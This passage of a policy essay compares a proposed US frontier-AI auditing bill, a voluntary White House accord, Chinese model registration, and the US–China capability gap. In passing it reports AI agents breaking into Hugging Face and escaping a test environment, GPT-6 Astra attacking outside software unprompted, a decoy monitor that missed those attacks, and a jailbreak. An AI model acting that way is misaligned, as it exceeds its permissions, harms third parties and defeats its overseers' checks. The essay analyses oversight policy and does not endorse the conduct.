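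| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an outside auditor every year, register with the government |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Keep a licensed auditor for continuous assessment |

A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned only $4 billion would not need a licensed auditor, though its models could be as dangerous as any other laboratory's. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law could stop covering dangerous models if training became more efficient.

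### What the auditors check

The bill calls a licensed auditor an independent verification organization (IVO). To get a license, an IVO must show a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security that it is independent of the AI industry and that the methods it proposes are adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation considers letting IVOs propose their own methods a strength. He argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that the bill can adapt as models change because it doesn't write technical standards into law.

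The IVO judges whether the company's safety plan, management, monitoring and safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

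This is close to the inequality in the first section, whose terms are so hard to estimate that two competent IVOs could examine the same company and disagree. The bill at least partly settles one argument by excluding information only if people can already get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't easily excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a foreign open-weight model gives it too.

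The regular cycle works like this:

1. At least once every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the company at the same time.
2. The company has 14 days to describe what it has done, or will do, about the corrections the IVO recommends.
3. The IVO has 7 days to give its opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company sends the government a summary with the IVO's opinion and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

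If new information overturns an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to file an extra report. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours.

Developers have a separate 72-hour deadline for reporting "critical safety incidents" such as stolen model weights or loss of control. OpenAI detected its agents' break-in on July 19, so it would have had to report it to the government by July 22 if an escape from a test environment counts as loss of control. The bill doesn't define that term. An IVO might have helped earlier, because its work covers models that only the company's staff use, and one OpenAI team had noticed warning signs in late May.

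The audit duties carry fines of up to $1 million a day per violation. But the bill doesn't directly require a company to make the corrections its IVO recommends. The company only has to describe its response. If the IVO considers that response inadequate, the government will know, and what happens next depends on the Commerce Secretary.

### The power to switch a model off

Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one still in training. The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.

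A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence. To issue a final order, which lasts 90 days, the Secretary needs a written finding, and each renewal needs a new one. A model could therefore be off the market for 135 days before the first renewal. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to 10 years.

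The order against Fable 5 came from the same cabinet post, but this procedure is much better. The Secretary would have to give reasons, describe any fix that would end the danger, and state the conditions for lifting the order. An order could also cover only certain users or uses, so one jailbreak wouldn't have to lead to a worldwide shutdown.

The bill also tries to stop officials from bypassing it by making Section 8 the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A future commerce secretary could avoid this limit by citing only the danger that foreign military intelligence services might get the model, which was part of the Commerce Department's rationale in June. The clause also makes an improper restriction unenforceable, but that does little for a company that gives in to a request, as OpenAI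 did with GPT-5.6.

The weakest safeguard is access to the courts. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. If the Secretary let that order expire, a company could lose a model for 45 days (Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18) and never get a ruling on whether the order was justified.

### What this saves and what it still costs

A developer can release a new model without waiting for an IVO's approval, as long as it publishes its report on the model by launch. The added delay in the first section's formula is therefore zero, leaving only the compliance cost.

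Continuous auditing could easily cost more than the $20 million assumed there, but it would still cost much less than waiting. If the largest companies each paid $100 million a year for it, that would equal the cost of two days of delay at $50 million a day, or about 3 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that a company at the top threshold spends on AI development.

Using the emergency power to suspend a model for 45 days would cost $11.25 billion, at the previous estimate of $250 million for each day that customers lose a model. A rule that delayed every release by 10 days would cost $500 million per model. The Act would therefore be cheaper than such a rule unless the Secretary suspended more than about 4.4 percent of models, or roughly one in 23, for the full 45 days.

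The bill's text solidly supports the complaint that audits and data sharing are burdens in themselves. An IVO could ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems. The company could impose security rules, but only narrow ones. Commerce and the Justice Department could demand the unredacted report and its supporting material, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive reports and could sue over violations. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time. Each of these gives another organization sensitive information about how a company's defenses work, so some of the overhead is a security risk.

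Smaller companies would mostly avoid this. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, promises that they can build new technology without "unnecessary federal red tape." Khan's tollbooth objection would apply to the middle tier. A company that just qualifies for that tier earns about $17 million a year and spends about $333 million on AI development. If its yearly audit cost $5 million, that would be 30 percent of its revenue but only 1.5 percent of its spending, and the investors who pay for its computing could presumably pay for the audit too.

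The bill would also remove some existing compliance work by overriding state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Obernolte and Trahan had argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that AI's risks cross state lines.

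The timing is awkward, though, because the override would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans. The IVOs would come later still, because officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest companies would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire one. Even if that license were issued on the day the rules were due, a company could wait about 18 months after the bill became law before hiring an IVO.

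### Who pays the auditor, and who decides?

Sexton sees advantages in private auditors, who may work at the industry's pace and be harder for the White House to pressure. But he warns that they could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit would pay them.

The bill addresses this only in part. An IVO can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether IVOs were independent. The bill forbids payment that depends on the result for the yearly compliance audit of large developers, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

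Fathom, an organization that supports independent verification, welcomes the prospect of verifiers competing for clients. Competition should lower prices and prevent queues, but nothing in the bill stops a company from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. Few developers meet both tests for the top tier, so an IVO that lost a single client might lose much of its income. Victims of a disaster could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. With so little threat of lawsuits, keeping IVOs strict depends heavily on officials being willing to revoke licenses.

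Sexton's second objection is that a private company will find it harder than a government agency to get classified information. This matters most for hacking. The benchmark the June executive order called for is classified, so an IVO without cleared staff couldn't use what may be the government's best measure of a model's cyber abilities. The bill lets an IVO hire specialist subcontractors, which could help if some of them have clearances.

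His third and most serious objection is that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier draft requires an IVO or the government to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. The developer's safety plan has to describe how the company makes that decision, but no outsider has to approve or reject it.

Suppose an IVO had discovered on August 27, a week before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that the model would attack outside software projects without being asked, and had concluded that its earlier favorable report no longer held. The IVO's extra report would have been due on September 3, release day, and OpenAI's answer to the government by September 24. Only a finding of imminent catastrophic risk would have brought in the Commerce Secretary sooner, and an IVO could reasonably have doubted that Astra's behavior in a simulation met that standard.

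Congress could close much of this gap without creating a government permit. It could require the IVO to state in writing, before each major release, whether the safeguards are adequate for that model. An auditor who already knows the company would mainly need to check what had changed. The company could still launch after a negative finding, but its directors, customers and insurers would know. This rule would bring back some risk of delay, especially when a developer releases four models in two months.

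### The White House Accord

The voluntary version came on September 29, 2026, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill in the Senate. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain, "super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred name for AI. The Accord calls for four layers of control:

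1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

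The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text leaves open whether the measures could be turned into law.

The companies set the first deadlines on December 3, when they met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a plan for the technical controls by December 31, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the January date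 as well.

These deadlines are soon but require little. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date obliges the auditors to finish their work. They may also spend January without a minimum standard to audit against. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas," a term the companies and the government had not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

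The Accord adds no delay to a release, and its cost depends mostly on what a company already does. OpenAI monitors its strongest models, so the first layer may require little new spending from it. To match OpenAI's monitoring, a company starting from scratch would have to spend about a fifth more on the computing it monitored. But it could choose something far cheaper, because nobody has set a minimum yet and there is no fine for falling short.

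| | FRONTIER Act, top tier | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every developer over the thresholds | Six companies that chose to sign |
| What the outside auditor judges | Whether the safeguards are adequate | Whether the controls work as intended |
| Who must receive the findings | The company, the government and, with redactions, the public | A committee of the company's board |
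| Consequence of ignoring the duties | Fines, and suspension if the danger is imminent | None |

Under the Accord, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended." OpenAI's decoy test of Astra did operate as intended, but it found no attacks, while AISI's simulations found many. An auditor who checked only that OpenAI had run its test properly, and not whether the test could detect such attacks, would have had nothing to report.

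The Accord can be expected to catch simpler failures, such as a monitor left off by mistake or a warning that never reached anyone senior, which are common enough to be worth catching. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety team might have acted on those warnings. Because the controls apply during training, they also cover models that a company never releases, which most pre-deployment reviews would miss.

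Voluntary private auditing does the least about the problem a mandatory rule is supposed to solve. The least careful developer can decline to join, or join and do very little, and the public may never find out.

### Developers call for a slower pace

The signatories didn't agree on what the Accord was for. David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and Basu describes him as treating the matter as settled. Dario Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start." That fits Anthropic's position since June, when it asked for the government to have the power to block releases.

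None of the Accord's four layers requires anyone to slow frontier development, although some industry leaders wanted that. According to the Free Press Journal, the White House meeting followed suggestions from technology bosses that companies should slow down or risk losing control. Basu calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, and reports that Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions."

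A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-5.6 while its American competitors kept selling. An agreed limit would reduce that risk. If every signatory had to stop at the same level of capability until its safeguards were adequate, none would lose customers to another by being careful, and the first to finish could move ahead. Each developer would wait only as long as its safety work took.

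Someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. If each company judged its own, the limit would be a promise much like the Accord. If competitors judged one another, each would have a reason to find fault with the leader. An outside body that could reject inadequate safeguards would avoid both problems, but it would be running an approval regime and would need staff, deadlines and appeals, as a government regime would.

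## Competition with China

If American companies agreed to slow down, or Congress made them wait, Chinese companies would be free to continue. This turns the overhead objection into a claim about national security.

People who invoke national security in this debate have at least four goals in mind, and a delay before release affects each one differently.

| Goal | Effect of a delay before release |
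|---|---|
| Keep American models ahead of Chinese ones | Harmful, but only slightly unless the delay also slows development |
| Spread American AI abroad | Harmful, because foreign customers wait or buy something else |
| Keep dangerous abilities from enemies and criminals | Helpful while the delay lasts, and for longer if testers get a flaw fixed |
| Give defenders time to repair their systems | Helpful if defenders have the model during the delay |

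When opponents of pre-deployment review discuss competition with China, they are usually concerned with keeping the country's lead in AI or protecting its exports, while supporters are usually concerned with keeping capabilities from enemies and helping defenders. Each side can be right about how review affects its own goal without having shown that review harms or helps the country on balance.

Exports matter because a factory or ministry that builds its software around one country's models may stay with them for years. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China, argues that China's strategy of publishing its models reinforces its industrial dominance. But exports make it harder to keep dangerous abilities from enemies, because the more widely a company sells a model, the more criminals and foreign agencies can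 reach it. A government would face this trade-off even if it never reviewed models before release.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. In a separate comparison that starts in January 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, trailed the best closed ones by four months.

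Government testers have measured the gap too. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute compared it and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with older American models at hacking, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| What the testers compared | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
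| Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, all abilities tested | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2, attack on a simulated company network | Just under 7 months | AISI |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind or eight, depending on the test, so a single figure for "the lead" hides a good deal.

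The disagreement was sharpest over Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described a much weaker model. The testers gave it 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The most serious result an attacker can get is to run code of their own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best models did it in 20 of 41 cases on average. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5.

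Both results can be true, because a model can catch up at web design well before it catches up at hacking. The hacking results matter more for national security. The blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall, and probably six, and added that the months are "denser" than they used to be.

These backward-looking estimates all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 distinguishes this from a forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap is more useful for deciding whether the United States has time for a review, but it is much less certain because it is a forecast.

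Recent news suggests that the gap between American and Chinese models may be growing. Z.AI, which makes GLM, had planned to release its next flagship in November 2026. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the delay on American safeguards against distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that a new American rule on overseas data centers could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas computing would stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

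The American lead in hardware is far larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which implies about 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

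One site is a rough guide to a company's total computing power, because the company can use several sites or rent computing abroad. But chip production shows a similar imbalance. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of the fast memory that AI chips need as Huawei in 2028, and to get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplying those figures, Huawei would produce about 1 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

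China trails the United States by months rather than years despite its shortage of chips, partly because following takes fewer resources than leading, and partly because Chinese developers use American models and hardware. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training on the output of American models.

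The size of the American lead over China depends partly on what American companies release. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that people who want American companies to slow down should ask how large the gap would be if those companies did. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other routes. American restraint would do little to slow the homegrown part.

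### Thirty, forty-five and ninety days

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, a measure from the research group METR that offers a way to convert days into capability. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

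In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The table compares that doubling time and the lead with the review periods in three proposals: 30 days in the president's June order, 45 in the bill Warner brought to the Senate floor, and 90 in the White House's leaked draft. The last column subtracts 20 days of in-house testing that could overlap with the review, as in the first section's example.

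| Window | Doublings of the time horizon | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 4-month lead after overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.27 | 14% | 25% | 8% |
| 45 days | 0.41 | 21% | 37% | 21% |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 42% | 74% | 57% |

METR found that the best public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer tasks. On the same trend, the best models available to customers would reach about 22 hours if they were 30 days older, about 20 hours if 45 days older, and about 15 hours if 90 days older.

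The trend also bears out the remark about denser months. At 3.6 months per doubling, a four-month gap is worth slightly more than one doubling, so a follower four months behind can handle tasks less than half as long. METR's 2025 paper had found a doubling time of about seven months, at which pace a seven-month gap was worth one doubling. The lead can shrink in months without shrinking much in ability. (This assumes that Chinese models follow the same trend, which METR's figure doesn't establish.)

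The table shows what the United States would lose if its developers stopped work for the whole window. On that assumption, a 90-day window looks like a serious strategic mistake and a 30-day window a noticeable setback. But a release gate by itself stops neither training nor the developer's own use of the model. The government also has the model, and selected partners may have it under the June order. The gate therefore delays only public access, not the country's most advanced capability.

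CAISI's comparison with DeepSeek used each country's best publicly released models. If every American release had come 30 days later, the measured American lead would have been a month shorter, even though American laboratories would have known just as much.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, reduces the loss further. Suppose a Chinese developer needs four months after an American release to build an equally good model. If it relies on the American model's answers throughout, a 30-day delay to the release also delays the Chinese model by 30 days, and the lead stays at four months. If it relies only on its own chips and data, its model arrives on the original date and the lead in public models falls to about three months. The actual lead would presumably be somewhere in between, but nobody has a good estimate of where.

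A delayed release can still slow development by reducing the revenue that helps pay for training the next model. At the first section's hypothetical cost of $50 million per day of delay, a developer that launches four models a year and loses ten days on each gives up $2 billion. That is 11 percent of the about $18 billion a year that a product earning $50 million every day would bring in. In the worst case, where the developer spends everything it earns on development and can't borrow, its development budget also falls by 11 percent.

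That is probably too high for a leading company, which keeps selling its previous model during the wait and can raise money from investors. It may be too low for a smaller company with one product and impatient investors. Developers also lose ten days of learning from how customers use each model.

With a license to begin training, by contrast, neither overlap nor early government access would restore the lost time. The sixty-day lag in the first section's example is half of a four-month lead.

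### China's own gate

Chinese developers wait for approval, at least before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, contrary to the first section's third premise that foreign rivals do not wait.

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on August 15, 2023. Anyone who offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register. That covers most chatbots. The process works roughly like this:

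1. The developer tests its model against a published standard and writes a report.
2. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labeling training data.
3. Officials check the documents and question the model themselves.
4. The national office decides, and publishes the names of the services that pass.

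A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model needs only a simpler local registration.

The standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), lists 31 risks, including inciting subversion, damaging the country's image, discrimination, infringing intellectual property and violating privacy. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 percent of a separate set that includes questions about China's political system and culture, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics.

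The list doesn't include a model's ability to break into a computer network or help someone build a biological weapon. China's pre-deployment review therefore takes up developers' time but gives little protection against the dangers that American proposals are meant to address. Consistent with this, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations.

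The measures set no deadline for officials to complete the security assessment, and the early waits were long. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on March 16, 2023. It opened the chatbot to the general public 168 days later, on August 31, when regulators cleared the first group of services. In the meantime, Baidu gave access to invited users, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, that staff had to ask other companies what to change, and that the process took months. Dean Ball made the same complaint about Washington's review two years later.

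The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 302 AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. So the process can handle hundreds of services, though many of them are far from the frontier.

Comparisons with American models show no visible sign that registration has slowed Chinese developers. By most of the measures above, the gap in 2026 was smaller than the average of seven months since 2023, and Z.AI's recent delay was reportedly due in part to American safeguards against distillation. This is fairly weak evidence, because the gap might have been even smaller without registration. The rules also apply only to services for the mainland public, so a developer can train a model, use it internally or sell it abroad without waiting for registration.

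For three years China has required its developers to get permission before launching models at home, but not before training them, and over the same period they have gained on the United States. An American approval requirement would also leave training alone, but unlike China's, it would cover exports unless Congress exempted them. Such an exemption would make little sense for hacking risks, because an attacker abroad can reach an American hospital as easily as one at home.

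### When the rival model is free to download

Castro's argument about open-weight models is harder to answer than the one about lost months. By this argument, if American reviewers hold back an American model, or require safeguards that block some legitimate work, customers who can't wait will turn to a Chinese model of nearly the same ability, which anyone can already download and no American official has reviewed. Attackers will use it too, partly because nobody can monitor what they do with it or cut them off. The United States would therefore lose sales without preventing the attacks.

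Good evidence supports much of this. AISI compared pairs of models on short hacking tasks that both could solve reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also describes GLM-5.2 as only a few months behind the frontier on ability but far behind on safety.

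Two releases in the summer of 2026 show how a developer could lose customers because of a delay. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after 13 days with selected partners, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. If the partner stage had lasted 30 days, GPT-5.6 would not have reached the public until July 26, and for ten days OpenAI's best public model to compare with Kimi K3 would have been GPT-5.5. Moonshot also planned to let customers download Kimi K3 on July 27. Axios reported that Kimi K3 was priced 40 percent below Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which it outranked in a general comparison of text answers. Any estimate of how many customers would have switched in those ten days, or how many would have stayed with Moonshot afterward, would be a guess.

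The claim about attackers is weaker than the claim about customers. An attacker who is turned away from the best American model and downloads a Chinese one gets a worse tool. In July 2026, the American model took over the target in about half of the Chrome tests, and the Chinese one never did. The worse tool may still be enough against a poorly defended target. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed the whole simulated attack on a company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts.

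Attackers would have most of these reasons to prefer an open-weight model even without review of American ones. American developers already monitor their customers and block hacking requests, and the price difference doesn't depend on review. Abolishing review would therefore bring few criminals back to OpenAI, where the company could watch them. The argument does show that review can't protect anyone from abilities already available for download.

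A sensible review would compare each new model with the best open-weight model available at the time to see what the new one adds. Under that test, the jailbreak of Fable 5 would have caused little alarm, since according to Anthropic the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. The 2024 Senate bill instead compares what people can do with a model to what they can do without it, which would lead officials to hold back American models for abilities anyone can already get.

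But a standard that moves with foreign models can only get looser. Each time a Chinese company publishes a more dangerous model, American companies are allowed to release an equally dangerous one, which Chinese companies can then learn from.

### Abiri's case against the race

This ratchet is close to what Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, calls "mutually assured deregulation" in his paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice," the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. In his account, its adherents think every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could achieve. Abiri doesn't dispute that countries are competing, but he argues that deregulation would deliver the promised security only if three assumptions held,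 and he rejects all three.

The first is that speed produces a lasting lead. He replies that AI capabilities spread too fast for that, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He argues that it makes no sense to trade permanent safety for an advantage that lasts only months.

He is right that leads have been short. But a gap in test scores can close while a gap in time persists, because scores bunch together near the top of a test, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models were behind throughout. Even a short lead can matter a lot. If a few months' head start lets a company automate its own AI research before its rivals do, the lead may grow. Fast diffusion also weakens the case for review, since a dangerous ability that spreads within months will appear in models that American review doesn't cover.

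The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri replies that good rules often speed it up by reducing uncertainty, that investment flows toward regulated markets, and that environmental standards helped create the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The evidence on approval regimes gives him less support. Rogers found more patents and more new companies after the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices, and the 1962 drug law very probably reduced the number of new drugs. Carmakers can sell as soon as they meet an emissions standard, whereas under an approval regime each product must wait for approval. Abiri's point about uncertainty has better support, because Stern found that published guidelines made FDA reviews faster.

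The third assumption is that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. In the near term, Abiri expects deregulation to help hostile states with cyberattacks and AI-generated propaganda. In the medium term, he expects it to remove obstacles to biological weapons, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and testing of models before release. In the long term, he expects it to push countries to deploy systems more capable than people before anyone can control them. This last danger doesn't depend on who wins the race, since an American system that escaped control would also harm Americans.

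Events since he wrote have partly supported his view on cyberattacks. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were American, and so was the model that attacked an open-source project during AISI's testing. A country that looks only at its rival's progress can miss damage done by its own companies. But a pre-release approval requirement would not have caught the model mainly responsible for the break-in, so the incident supports oversight in general more than approval before release.

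Abiri is also arguing against people who would dismantle oversight altogether. His argument shows that "China won't wait" cannot settle the matter by itself, but it doesn't establish whether Congress should choose 21 days or 95. Someone could accept everything he says and still think the 95-day review in the 2024 bill is too burdensome for what it adds.

He also doesn't solve the problem that one country can't create mutual restraint alone. If the United States tests models for hacking ability and China tests them for subversion, American restraint delays the most dangerous models but doesn't stop models developed with less care from following.

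### What defenders could do with the time

Even a delay of a few months can help defenders secure computer systems. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities from models without safeguards. If the gap of four to seven months holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, an open-weight model as good at hacking will arrive between January and April 2027. AISI is uncertain whether the gap will change, and warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the biggest recent jumps in ability.

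Early access of the kind the June order offers trusted partners can help protect defenders in two ways. During a 30-day window, they have the new model and attackers don't, unless someone steals it. The window also delays the open-weight copy by up to 30 days if foreign developers need the American model's answers to build their own. Measured against a gap of four to seven months, that delay gives defenders up to 14 to 25 percent more time. If foreign developers work independently, the copy arrives when it would have anyway, and defenders gain only the window.

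The gap is among the best-measured quantities in this debate, and it has been shrinking. AISI found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. We have much less evidence about how well defenders use the time. A bank with a large security team can fix a great deal in a month, but a rural hospital that never hears about the program gets nothing from it. A security company outside the group of partners gets nothing either, and has to work with an older model until the public release.

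An exclusive window helps defenders most when it is short and includes many partners. A 90-day window for 20 companies would delay everyone else's defenses by three months and use up most of a four-month lead in public models.

### Would foreign buyers prefer a reviewed model?

Rasser claims that a rigorous American review would help sell models abroad. If so, the export argument would become an argument for review, because the resulting certificate would win some sales even though a month's delay would lose others. Abiri's view that investment flows toward regulated markets also supports review.

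Buyers may value a certificate. Open-weight models are now close to closed ones in ability, cheaper, and much worse on safety, so safety is one of the few areas where an American company can clearly compete. A foreign bank can't easily test for itself whether a model will attack outside software when given a hard task. AISI had to build elaborate simulations to discover that GPT-6 Astra would do this.

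But the claim is still a hypothesis, because its supporters have not identified a buyer who chose an American model because a government body had tested it. The nearest parallel is the medical device market, where Grennan and Town found patterns suggesting that stricter American testing helped buyers learn which products work. Those buyers were choosing products for their own patients, whereas much of the harm from a frontier model falls on people other than its buyer, and the buyer may not pay extra to protect them.

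Open-weight models also give users a dependable base that the provider can't change or withdraw, which AISI lists among their benefits. No certificate can match this advantage. Foreign customers had an obvious reason to care about it after the June order cut them off from Fable 5 overnight. A law specifying when Washington may withdraw a model and how much notice customers get would help somewhat, but buyers who have already downloaded a Chinese model can keep using it whether or not they get notice.
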